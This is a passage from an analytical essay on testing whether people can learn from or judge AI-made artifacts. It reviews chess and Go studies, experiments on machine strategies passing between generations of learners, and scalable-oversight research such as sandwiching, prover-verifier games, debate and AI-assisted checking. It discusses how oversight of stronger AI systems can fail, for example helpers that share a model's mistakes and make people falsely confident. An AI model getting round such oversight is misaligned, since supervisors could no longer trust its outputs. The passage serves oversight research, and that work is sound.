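The preprint gave only percentages, and the published paper adds these counts. The one figure that changed between the versions is the fourth player's final score. It was 44% in the preprint, which matches 7 puzzles solved out of 16, but the published count is 7 out of 15, or 47%. The published table still gives that player's improvement as 6 percentage points, although its counts imply 9.

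Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. Everyone improved, and the combined rise from 25% to 47% is large for people with so little left to learn. But the gain was only 11 puzzles, and the study had no control group. Schut and colleagues compared their machine student with one that studied random positions, and they could have run a similar control with people by giving some of the grandmasters AlphaZero's lines from unrelated games.

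Without that comparison, it's hard to tell what the players learned. The researchers say the study phase may have primed the players to look for complex, counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with top players, who look for such moves anyway. That is reasonable, but a player who has seen a dozen surprising solutions in a row also knows what kind of answer to expect, and strong players are good at using hints. Studying one concept's puzzles also made the machine student better at random positions, which is some reason to take the worry seriously. Chance may have contributed too, since the player who started with no correct answers could only improve, and the one who started with the most gained the least.

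In Schut and colleagues' results by concept, scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average rise was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. If that error is meant to reflect variation between concepts, it is too small. With 8 rises, 2 falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the standard error must be at least 0.32, which would put the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero instead of about 7. Some evidence of improvement across the whole batch remains, but it is much weaker than the published figures suggest. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

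The small numbers are a more serious problem for a filter, which has to accept or reject individual artifacts. Each concept went to one player, who had four puzzles before study and four after. A player who learns nothing and has a 25% chance of solving any puzzle, the group's average at the start, would still do better in the second round about 34% of the time. One extra puzzle raises the score by 0.25, enough to clear the pass mark of 0.20 from the earlier example, so the filter would approve about a third of the concepts that teach nothing. Detecting a true rise from 25% to 47% with 80% reliability would take about 70 puzzles per round for each concept. These players attempted 12 to 16 per round across all their concepts, a number the researchers kept low to avoid overburdening them.

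Each player was taught different concepts, so we also cannot tell whether the first player learned better than the fourth or was given easier concepts.

### Agreeing with AlphaZero

In this study, an answer was correct only if it matched AlphaZero's. The preprint counted even a matching move as wrong if the player's reasoning was wrong, which guards against lucky guesses. A different move that was nearly as good earned no credit.

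Whether agreement is the right score depends on the purpose. Someone overseeing a machine wants to predict what it will do, and agreement measures that directly. A player wants to win games, so a better score would be how much each move reduces the chance of winning. Schut and colleagues point out that the two can differ, because AlphaZero plays for the best result against perfect replies, while people also exploit their opponents' limited time and energy.

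The study did not test whether the new concepts improved anyone's results in real games. Broader evidence from chess is discouraging so far. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) analyzed 11.6 million decisions by elite players and found that the quality of their moves mostly improved steadily over four decades. Neural-network engines, which arrived in the late 2010s, had no significant effect on the best players. The data end in 2021, which left little time for an effect to appear. Players had also been learning from engines stronger than themselves since around 2000, so the newer engines may have had less to add.

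### Professional Go players after AlphaGo

Go players had no such head start, because no program was better than the best professionals until AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. That makes Go better for studying what experts can learn from a machine that suddenly overtakes them. There is also much more data than in the chess experiment, and the results show what players have retained, since they can't consult an engine during a professional game.

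Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used a superhuman program to judge more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. As Scientific American reported, the quality of decisions stayed about level for 66 years and began to climb after AlphaGo's victories. Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, new moves contributed less to good play on average than familiar ones, but afterwards more novelty was associated with better decisions. This suggests that players were not merely copying a fixed list of machine moves, although a move that is new to the historical record can still come straight from an engine.

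A rise after 2016 could have causes other than AI. Bilalić and colleagues describe a natural experiment that gives stronger evidence of AI's effect. Korean players serving in the army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. Military service probably interferes with training in other ways too, but the chess study had no comparison of this kind.

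How the players saw the machine's play also seems to have mattered. The public could watch AlphaGo's match games in 2016, but professionals could not run a similar program themselves until Leela was released in February 2017. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) found that seeing an AI's actions alone may not improve human decisions much, but seeing its reasoning processes seems to. An engine's reasoning consists of evaluations and possible continuations, with no explanation in words, and the grandmasters studied much the same kind of material. Experts can apparently supply much of the explanation themselves, which would be hard for the crowdworkers who failed to learn a seven-clause rule from words and pictures.

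### Which professionals gained most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, compared 749,190 moves by professional players with a Go program's choices. Move quality improved most early in the game, when uncertainty is highest. According to the 2023 version of the study, gains were larger for younger players and for players in countries with more exposure to AI.

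*The dual edges of AI* (2025), a second study by the same team, examined nearly 70,000 games from 2003 to 2021. It defined a standard pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner of the board. Professionals had refined these patterns over centuries, but gave up many of them almost at once. The pattern that became most popular had hardly ever appeared before Leela, and soon made up 18.7% of all those played. The combined share of the four most common patterns rose from between 8% and 13% to as much as 37%.

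The strongest players changed their play the most. By 2021, the ten leading patterns made up 66.8% of the patterns played by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% of those played by the bottom tenth, up from a few percent in both groups in 2003. Choi and colleagues suggest that, because the program does not explain its choices, only players with enough knowledge can work out why a pattern is good and how to continue from it.

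This is plausible, but the data show which patterns people played, not how well they understood them. Top players may also have spent more time with the programs or had more to lose by falling behind. The bottom tenth changed nearly as much, which suggests that most professionals could use the new patterns to some degree. Choi and colleagues note that their result differs from the usual finding, which they also reached in their own study of move quality, that AI helps less skilled workers most. The two findings are compatible because weaker professionals have more bad moves to eliminate, while stronger ones may adopt unfamiliar ideas faster. An operator who chose experts as the reference would therefore rank the same experts differently by improvement in move quality than by change in the patterns they played.

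Memorization could explain part of the improvement in openings, because players can prepare them at home with an engine. After Leela's release, professionals spent less time on the standard patterns and more on later stages, where preparation is of little use. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on those stages in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*. They represent the board as a network of stone groups and disputed areas. Two of these are strongly linked if random extra moves tend to shift the likely ownership of both. They measure tension by the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board at once.

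In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. So professionals now keep more conflicts open at once, much as engines do. But the increase began eight years before AlphaGo's match, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo cannot be the whole cause.

Playing like an engine is also easier than playing as well as one. Players have learned to enter complex positions, but they still cannot handle them as reliably as the machines. In balanced positions, professionals made more errors as the middlegame went on, while the engines' error rates seemed to stay low. The same measure would not work for every observer, because beginners' games also have high tension. Beginners leave many uncoordinated fights unresolved, so a filter that treated rising tension as a sign of learning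 would give them credit for playing badly.

### When only a few people understand

Experts are the right reference for finding the most advanced artifacts that people can still learn from. A filter based on novices would have rejected the queen sacrifice, and probably all the chess concepts. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn AlphaZero concepts that were new to humans. They say that other groups might need different teaching methods.

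The disadvantage of using experts is that a system could keep passing while everyone else, including strong club players, lost track of what it was doing. Experts are also too scarce to test a steady stream of artifacts, so an operator would have to leave most of the testing to a machine student, as Schut and colleagues did.

*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* describes noticeable improvement among both amateur and professional Go players since superhuman programs became common study tools. But amateurs could use those programs themselves, so their improvement doesn't show that they learned from experts.

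The four grandmasters may not have been able to pass on much, since a person can improve at puzzles without being able to say what they have learned. The researchers tried to describe one concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but admitted that it was not clear exactly what its puzzles had in common. The grandmaster who studied that concept still went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

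An operator could require that an expert both learn from an artifact and teach what they learned to others. The expert would write a lesson about the artifact for people one level down, perhaps strong amateurs in chess, and the artifact would pass only if those people also learned from the lesson. This would take more time and reject some ideas that experts can use but not explain, but every artifact that passed would come with a lesson that had worked for people other than the expert.

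## Whole populations: a machine's strategy passed between people

When an expert learns something from a machine and teaches it to others, the idea can spread from person to person or die out. Testing this chain of learners can give a different result from testing people one at a time, because "the population" can mean either the average member or the whole group. The average member has to learn the artifact personally, while the group keeps an idea as long as someone knows it and someone else can learn it from them. For example, few people in a town can set a broken bone, but the town keeps the skill as long as its doctors train new ones.

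In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether groups can keep a strategy that a machine found. They recruited 1,155 people online. *Nature Communications* published the study in 2026, according to the German science news service idw.

### Five generations of players

Participants earned points by making ten moves through a network of 12 nodes and 30 links. Each link had a reward between −50 and +400 points, and players could see only the links leading out of their current node. The network had four hidden levels. Moves within the lowest level paid up to 200 points, so a cautious player could earn at most 2,000. Climbing to the top level meant taking at least three losses of 50 points, but moves there could pay 400. The best possible score was therefore

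3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650

Most people avoid early losses, and the researchers designed the task so that this habit would hide the best strategy from them.

The researchers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, machine players took three of the eight places in the first generation. These programs had trained by trial and error for about five minutes, settling on the cautious strategy before they discovered the better one. The people in the first generation also had five minutes to practice, which was enough for six networks.

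Players in later generations practiced on two networks, then saw the average scores of five players drawn at random from the previous generation. They picked one to learn from, knowing that some might be machines but not which ones. On each of four networks, they watched a replay of that player's moves, repeated them, and then tried the network by themselves. Finally, they solved four new networks alone, which provided the test on unseen problems needed to measure the learning gain. The next generation could learn from these solutions, but players passed on only their moves, without any explanation.

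Of the 600 people in the all-human groups, one found the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In all 15 mixed groups, at least one person learned it from the machines. Nine of those groups still had it in the last generation. In the generation right after the machines, 90% of players chose a machine to learn from. By the last generation, every player in the mixed groups had a line of chosen teachers that led back to a machine.

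Brinkmann and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and registered their predictions in advance, so their study is stronger evidence of a machine's influence than the records of professional Go. How often groups keep the strategy is less certain. Nine of the 15 groups did, but with so few groups, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%. A group also counted as having kept the strategy if its best player averaged more than 2,000 points, so one skilled person was enough. If groups continued to drop the strategy at the same rate, half of the nine would lose it within about four more generations.

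### Choosing whom to copy

Learners saw the scores before choosing a teacher, so the groups could keep a strategy that most members lacked. Suppose that one person in a group of eight knows the strategy. If the next eight players each copied somebody at random, the skilled person would have one pupil on average. But each player can compare five candidates and copy the best. The skilled person has a 5/8 chance of being among those five, and so has five pupils on average.

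Suppose also that one pupil in four masters the strategy. This rate is a guess, but with it about four in ten groups of this size would lose the strategy by the last generation, as happened here. If learners copy at random, the skilled person passes the strategy to 0.25 people on average, and there is a 78% chance that nobody in the next generation learns it. If they choose whom to copy by score, the average rises to 1.25 and the chance of loss falls to 26%.

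More generally, if each learner can compare m people and a share s of those who copy a skilled person succeed, knowledge that is still rare in a group tends to spread when

m · s > 1

With random copying, m is 1, so rare knowledge cannot be expected to spread. The calculation also shows why a group can keep a strategy that its typical member never learns. The share who know it will settle at or below s, so if s is under one half, most members will not know the strategy, however many generations pass.

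The rule depends on people being able to see who is doing well. In the experiment, participants saw exact scores, and the machines and people in the list looked alike. Learners who distrust machines, or who cannot tell a good result from a lucky one, would choose less well.

### Hard to find but possible to pass on

Brinkmann and colleagues also built a simulation to vary how hard the best strategy is to find and pass on. Simulated players used one of three strategies, worth 600, 1,400 or 2,200 points on average. First-generation players worked on six tasks and explored on about half of them. A person with a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the best strategy each time they explored would have about a 0.3% chance overall. The simulated machines were 1,000 times more likely to find it on each try, so their overall chance would be about 98%.

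In the simulation, machines made a lasting difference only when people would rarely find the strategy themselves and passing it on was moderately difficult. Each generation rediscovers an easy strategy without help, while one that is too hard to pass on disappears soon after the machines do. The benefit from machines appeared at discovery rates between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, and it almost vanished when learners copied somebody at random.

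The simulation probably makes choosing by score look easier than it usually is. The average rewards are 800 points apart and vary randomly with a standard deviation of only about 14 points, so users of the best strategy nearly always stand out. In medicine or investment, luck affects results so much that a better method may take years to show.

The researchers also needed ten rounds of pilots to get the real task right. In the first round, people watched the best strategy and still failed to repeat it. In the second, only four of ten repeated it, even with written instructions. A simpler version was too easy, because some people found the strategy without help. Players also struggled when the best strategy called for an exact number of large losses, so in the final version they could simply take every loss they met. In the last pilot, nine of 20 people copied the strategy without error. That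 is better than the one in four assumed above, perhaps because people in the pilot learned from a program's demonstrations, while people in later generations had to learn from other people's imperfect play.

The experiment shows that people can learn some strategies that are nearly impossible for them to discover. It doesn't show how common such strategies are, because the researchers adjusted the task until it had one.

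### What the typical player could state

Players also described their approach in writing. Three annotators, who did not know which kind of group a player was in, checked whether each description mentioned deliberately accepting losses. In the later generations of the mixed groups, 2.7% of people mentioned this before they had watched anyone else play and 39.8% did so afterwards. The share afterwards was between about 30% and 50% in each generation. In the all-human groups, 1.9% mentioned it after the lessons.

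An operator might require that the typical person, meaning more than half of those tested, be able to state what an artifact teaches. This rule would have rejected the strategy, although nine of the 15 groups were still using it four generations after the machines had played.

The contrast may be less sharp than it appears. The 39.8% includes the groups that lost the strategy, so the share in the nine successful groups was presumably higher, possibly as high as 66%. Players also earned nothing for their descriptions and knew that nobody would learn from what they wrote, so some may have understood more than they expressed. But a good description did not guarantee good play. In the first generation of the all-human groups, about seven of 120 people mentioned accepting losses, but none of them found the winning strategy.

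A rule based on the mean score could easily have accepted the machine's strategy. In the last generation, people in the mixed groups averaged about 1,815 points, 229 more than people in the all-human groups. The lead had been 405 points in the generation that learned directly from the machines. It shrank because the mixed groups got slightly worse and the all-human groups improved. Few people may have scored near 1,815, since this average probably combines some players who mastered the strategy and passed 2,000 with many others who scored well below that.

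### When the mean hides opposite effects

Averaging can also hide that one lesson suits some people and hinders others. In *The expertise reversal effect*, Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) gave that name to a pattern in studies of teaching where methods that work very well with beginners can stop working, or even do harm, with more experienced learners.

Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller gave an early demonstration in 1998. They taught trainees to read electrical wiring diagrams, either with explanations embedded in the diagram or with the diagram alone. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reports the results as effect sizes (differences between two averages, in standard deviations). Beginners did better with the explanations, by 1.67 on a test of operation and troubleshooting and by 1.89 on fault-finding. After intensive training,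 trainees did better with the bare diagram, by 0.44 and 0.88 respectively.

Kalyuga attributes the reversal to the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. For beginners, the text substitutes for knowledge they lack. Advanced learners already have that knowledge, so they spend effort matching the text to what they know and have less left for learning.

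Later evidence points the same way. Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues (2025) combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. According to Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, people with little prior knowledge learned more from teaching with a lot of support, by 0.505 standard deviations. People with more prior knowledge learned more from teaching with little support, by 0.428. In a class with equal numbers of each, the average difference would be roughly

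(0.505 − 0.428) / 2 ≈ 0.04

A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the amount of support hardly matters, even though it matters a good deal to nearly every participant.

These figures compare two ways of teaching, so a negative number does not mean that people would have been better off without a lesson. For a filter, the effect therefore matters mainly for the explanation that comes with an artifact. The effect is also weak evidence about grandmasters, because Kalyuga uses "expert" for anyone fluent in a narrow class of tasks, which can include preschool children who are good at folding paper, and the trainees became more advanced within weeks.

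The effect also does not always run in the expected direction. In a chemistry lesson Kalyuga describes, added pictures helped only the less knowledgeable pupils when the material was simple, but helped everyone when it was very complex. Similarly, the short explanations in the circuit trial seemed to help only those who started out strongest. This is likely because someone who knows more than their classmates can still be a beginner when the material is hard.

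There is less evidence about explanations of what a machine does. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) cites a finding by Paleja and colleagues that such explanations can make experts perform worse. However, its own small experiment found no significant difference between conditions (p = .151).

A recent classroom experiment shows how much a mean can conceal. Tithi, Tian and colleagues taught logic proofs to 155 computer science undergraduates (*Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples*, 2026). Between ordinary practice problems, one group read complete solutions, another fixed errors in solutions, and a third filled in missing steps with hints. On a final test without hints, the group that read solutions averaged 67.8 out of 100. The other two averaged 72.3 and 72.4, so their lessons were about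 equally good by mean score.

They helped different students, however. The table shows the improvement over reading complete solutions, with students divided at the median of their starting scores.

| Lesson and measure | Weaker starters | Stronger starters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors: accuracy, in percentage points | −0.7 | +8.2 | +3.6 |
| Filling gaps: accuracy, in percentage points | +6.9 | +5.3 | +6.0 |
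| Fixing errors: minutes saved per problem | 1.9 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Filling gaps: minutes saved per problem | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Fixing errors significantly helped only the students who started out stronger, while filling gaps most clearly helped the weaker ones. Weaker students may not know enough to find an error in a proof that looks finished. Both analyses point to this split, but the strength of the subgroup results depends on the method. For example, the accuracy gain for weaker students has a p-value of .013 in one analysis and below .001 in the other.

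### Alternatives to the mean

An operator who wants to protect particular people can replace the mean with another rule. The main options are the following.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| The mean gain must reach a mark | Nobody in particular, since it counts only the total | Any minority whose losses are smaller than other people's gains |
| A low percentile must reach a mark | The slowest learners | Advanced learners, who get fewer difficult artifacts |
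| The worst-off group must reach a mark | Whichever group gains least | Slow learners inside a group with a good average |
| A set share of people must pass | People who need enough others to understand | Everyone who fails, however badly |
| The group must keep the artifact | People who can rely on others' knowledge | People who have to act on it alone |

A low-percentile rule is equivalent to a set-share rule, because requiring the 10th percentile of scores to reach a mark is the same as requiring 90% of people to reach it. The result therefore depends mostly on the share chosen. A requirement of 90% protects slow learners, while 30% only ensures that a sizeable minority understands. Brinkmann and colleagues' strategy would pass at 30% and fail at 50% if passing means being able to state it.

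A percentile works better when applied to final performance than to each person's improvement. Short tests are noisy, so the people with the lowest measured gains will include many who were unlucky on the second test. The operator can instead compare the share of people who pass after studying the artifact with the share who pass without it. For the network strategy, these shares would be 39.8% and 1.9%, with the all-human groups as the comparison.

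Protecting the worst-off group works only if the operator has defined the right groups. In the logic experiment, a rule that no group's accuracy may fall would rule out fixing errors, because weaker starters were 0.7 points less accurate. That difference is far too small to distinguish from chance, so the rule needs a margin for error or larger groups. Averaging over all starters would hide the problem, much as the 60/40 mean in the invented scheduling example let through a strategy that made novices worse. A sensible operator would also ask whether the lesson could go only to the stronger starters, because rejecting it for everyone would deny them an 8.2-point gain in accuracy.

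Testing whether a group keeps an artifact protects the chance of learning it later from another person, which the other rules do not. It offers little protection to anyone who must act on the artifact now and has no skilled person to ask. The test is also impractical for artifacts that take long to learn. The 15 mixed groups needed 555 people for about 14 minutes each, or some 127 hours in total, and payments came to roughly £1,600. That is affordable for a strategy people can learn in minutes, but the same design would need more than ten years of study time for one that takes a week to learn.

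A simpler test would examine a single link in the chain. The operator could teach the artifact to a few people, let each of them teach others, and measure the share s of those pupils who master it. Multiplying s by m, the number of possible teachers a learner can realistically compare, gives a rough forecast of whether the group will keep the artifact. A product well above 1 suggests it will, provided learners can tell which teachers are good at it.

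## AI-assisted readers: non-experts judging work with a model's help

If non-experts with a language model's help could judge artifacts as well as experts do, an operator could recruit almost anyone as the reference observer. Most of the evidence on this comes from research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are better than their supervisors at the task.

### Sandwiching

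In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed an experiment called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model can do better than most people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get expert-level work out of the model, using any technique that doesn't rely on experts or on anything experts have already written. Experts take part only at the end, when they grade the result. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system that outperformed all human experts, except that experts can still catch their mistakes.

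Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first test in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. One task used multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The other used questions about a story of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, which was too short to read the story, but the model had the full text.

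| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the model beat both the model alone and unaided people by about ten points or more, and closed half to two-thirds of the gap between unaided people and experts. They were also overconfident. On the exam questions, the four-person vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 questions, and 19% of those answers were wrong.

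The results cover only eight people. Bowman and colleagues hired five for each task and excluded one from each group because they scored 84% and 89% without help. Excluding them was reasonable for a sandwiching experiment, which needs people who know less than the model, but it means the study's observers were all people who needed the help. The excluded participant in the exam group did better alone than the other four did with the model, even when the four pooled their votes.

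### Why the pairs did well

The participants credited their success to cross-examining the model, for example by asking about each option separately and looking for contradictions. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the data and suggested a simpler explanation, that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This fits the finding that, on the exam questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

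A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Each question had four options, so someone who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4. A score of 57.2% implies that k is about 0.43. If this person copies the model's direct answer whenever they don't know, and the model does as well on those questions as on the others, the expected score is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

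The participants scored 0.754. The close match is partly luck, since questions that people find hard are probably harder for the model too. But it shows that the pairs could have done this well without anyone evaluating the model's reasoning. If that is what happened, their advantage would disappear once the model knew everything its user knew.

Recchia and colleagues tested this with two-option questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, which few participants knew anything about. The 192 participants got 55% right alone and 71% after talking to a model, less than the 75% they would have got by accepting all the model's answers.

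In a longer experiment, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer to each of 48 questions and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. The model was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers scored 74%, or 73% if they also had a model-written list of things to check. Their research made them more confident in the model's answers even when those answers were wrong. A separate group of ten people who searched the web without AI help also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

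### Newer results

An assisted reader also has to give the model the information it needs. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong. When the researchers entered the full scenarios themselves, the answers from three models included a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. When participants talked to the same models, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of cases, often because people left out symptoms. These participants gave a relevant condition in their final answer less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than people who used a search engine or whatever else they would use at home.

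The participants were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, compared with 39% of those the participants finally listed. The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms.

Some training in the field seems to help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomized trial with 68 students, 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with a model and 32.4% without one. The cases and models differed from those in the British study, so the contrast is only suggestive. Novices can also benefit. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across a set of biology tests, and often brought their scores close to or above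 those of experts.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, got more accurate results by dividing the work between people and an AI system than either got alone. People recruited online and the AI system separately checked 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. The AI system judged 87.7% of them correctly, and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system was least confident, its accuracy was only 60.5%, while people's was 71.3%. Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI system raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or 91.3% when people could also see evidence the system had found. This works only as long as people still do better on some cases and the operator can tell which ones.

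### Writing for a weaker checker

Instead of helping the reader, an operator can train the system to write more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this with grade-school math problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The aim was for the pair to have two properties:

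- Completeness: for every problem x, the prover's solution h(x) is correct, and the verifier accepts it, so v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- Soundness: for every problem x and every prover π′ of the same kind, if π′(x) is wrong, the verifier rejects it, so v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

Real models can only approximate this. Training alternated between the two models over several rounds. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. In a second role, it wrote convincing but wrong solutions to train the verifier to catch errors.

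The human checkers were contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors grew slower and less accurate. When training included the verifier, their accuracy on the helpful solutions rose from round to round. By the end, they judged the helpful solutions as accurately as they had judged the untrained model's solutions, although the trained model solved more problems. Their accuracy on the deliberately wrong solutions fell, but that finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

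The clearer model still solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to translate its solutions into a form that is easier to check. This did not reduce accuracy, but the method has not yet been tested with people.

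This method also requires choosing a reader, in this case the verifier. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's computing power worked well. One with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as large as the prover led to solutions that were often correct but hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues caution that better settings might have made the other two sizes work.

Most adults can solve grade-school math problems if they have time, so the contractors, with their 45-second limit, lacked time rather than knowledge. Writing that suits them may not suit someone who lacks the background. Researchers also don't agree on a standard reader. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some define legibility by whether a weak checker can reject bad answers, and others by whether a person can follow the reasoning. It also warns that reasoning can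 look coherent at each step and still skip something that only a strong model could fill in.

### Judging an artifact and learning from it

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people could tell correct solutions from wrong ones, not whether reading the solutions made anyone better at math. People can judge a solution correctly without learning anything from it. For example, anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but doing so doesn't teach them how to find the factors of a number. Correct judgments can be even weaker evidence of learning when the reader has a model's help, because the model may do the checking as well.

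An operator therefore needs to measure both how often people reach correct verdicts with the model's help and their retained learning, the gain that remains when they no longer have the model. A filter that used only the first measurement would protect people who rely on the verdicts, but it could approve many correct artifacts from which nobody learned anything.

Oversight studies rarely measure learning. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a partial exception. People judged answers before and after a debate between AI systems, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). On related subtopics, it rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The paper describes this as a transfer of the benefit, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence that people learned something they could use elsewhere.

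Kim and colleagues propose agentic interpretability, in which a model fits its explanations to what the user knows in order to help them learn. The model also acts without being asked, for example by setting quizzes. Kim and colleagues imagine a chess tutor built on a system like AlphaZero. If a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, the tutor would design puzzles just beyond what the player can solve alone.

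They also suggest testing the learner on new examples after the conversation. Let f be a function that assigns each input x and output y the correct label c for some machine concept, such as whether a chess position calls for a certain strategy. The learner predicts a label ĉ for each example, and the score is how often ĉ equals c = f(x, y). If the learner can't consult the tutor during the test, this measures learning directly.

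Kim and colleagues illustrate their proposal with hypothetical examples but don't test it in an experiment, and they acknowledge its limits. Even a cooperative model often can't accurately report the causes of its behavior, so its explanations may be wrong. The model's representation of the user may also change its behavior in unwanted ways. Results are hard to replicate because every user has a different conversation.

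Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as the learners to save money during development. The medical study gives reason for caution, because when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated patients, the simulated patients' scores were higher than real people's scores and only weakly related to them.

### When the helper makes the same mistakes

In the first experiments by Bowman and by Recchia and their colleagues, the helper was the same model whose answers people were trying to judge. Suppose that a share e of a system's artifacts are wrong, and that the helper approves a wrong artifact with probability c. A reader who always follows the helper will then accept wrong artifacts at a rate of

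e · c

If the helper comes from the same system and repeats its mistakes, c is close to 1 and the helper catches almost none of them. Worse, the reader may still feel more confident.

A helper that errs as often as the system can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the system is wrong 25% of the time, and an independent helper misjudges 25% of both correct and wrong artifacts. The reader then accepts wrong artifacts in only 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6%, of all cases. However, the helper also rejects a quarter of the correct artifacts, and someone has to settle the 37.5% of cases where it disagrees with the system. Two models trained on much the same text will probably share some mistakes, so real values of c should lie between these extremes.

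Non-experts may themselves be able to settle some disagreements between AI helpers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the helpers reduced their disagreements to simpler points that a weaker judge could check, which raised the judge's accuracy by 12.9% on average. Recchia and colleagues found that reading arguments for both answers before talking to the model made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

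What the helper shows also matters. When Jain and colleagues displayed the AI system's reasoning and verdict, people did better than unaided people when the verdict was right but worse when it was wrong. When the researchers showed only search results and quotations from websites, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI system was right and did not fall where it was wrong. People could check the quotations, which the AI system had chosen but not written.

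In a later round with the same pool of participants, the quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI system's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. Unaided accuracy across all the sentences had by then risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Some of that rise may reflect who chose to come back, but an operator can't assume that help that works for beginners will keep working as they gain experience.

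The model helping the reader also has to improve as the system being judged improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models write answers that are harder to criticize, though they are also better critics. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

Expert spot checks can show whether assisted readers' approvals are still reliable. If an expert examines 100 randomly chosen artifacts that assisted readers have approved and finds no errors, the true error rate is below 3% with about 95% confidence. The operator has to repeat the check whenever the system or the helper changes, and errors outside the sample still get through. The method also needs experts who can judge the artifacts without the same helper, and they are harder to find when mathematicians themselves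 use AI to read long machine-written proofs. While such experts are available, the operator can also test for learning by giving the readers who approved the sampled artifacts related problems to solve without the model.

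## Trials of AI tutors: what learners keep when the tool is removed

If AI tutors make people more capable, a reference observer fixed at today's abilities will slowly go out of date, and the operator of a filter will have a reason to raise the observer's assumed ability. But raising it would let through artifacts that people cannot use by themselves if tutors help only while people are using them. Several randomized trials help show which is the case, although they tested tutoring in ordinary school and university subjects rather than on machine-made artifacts.

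Because a tutor can also help during the test itself, researchers measure retained learning by allowing the tutor during study and withholding it during the test:

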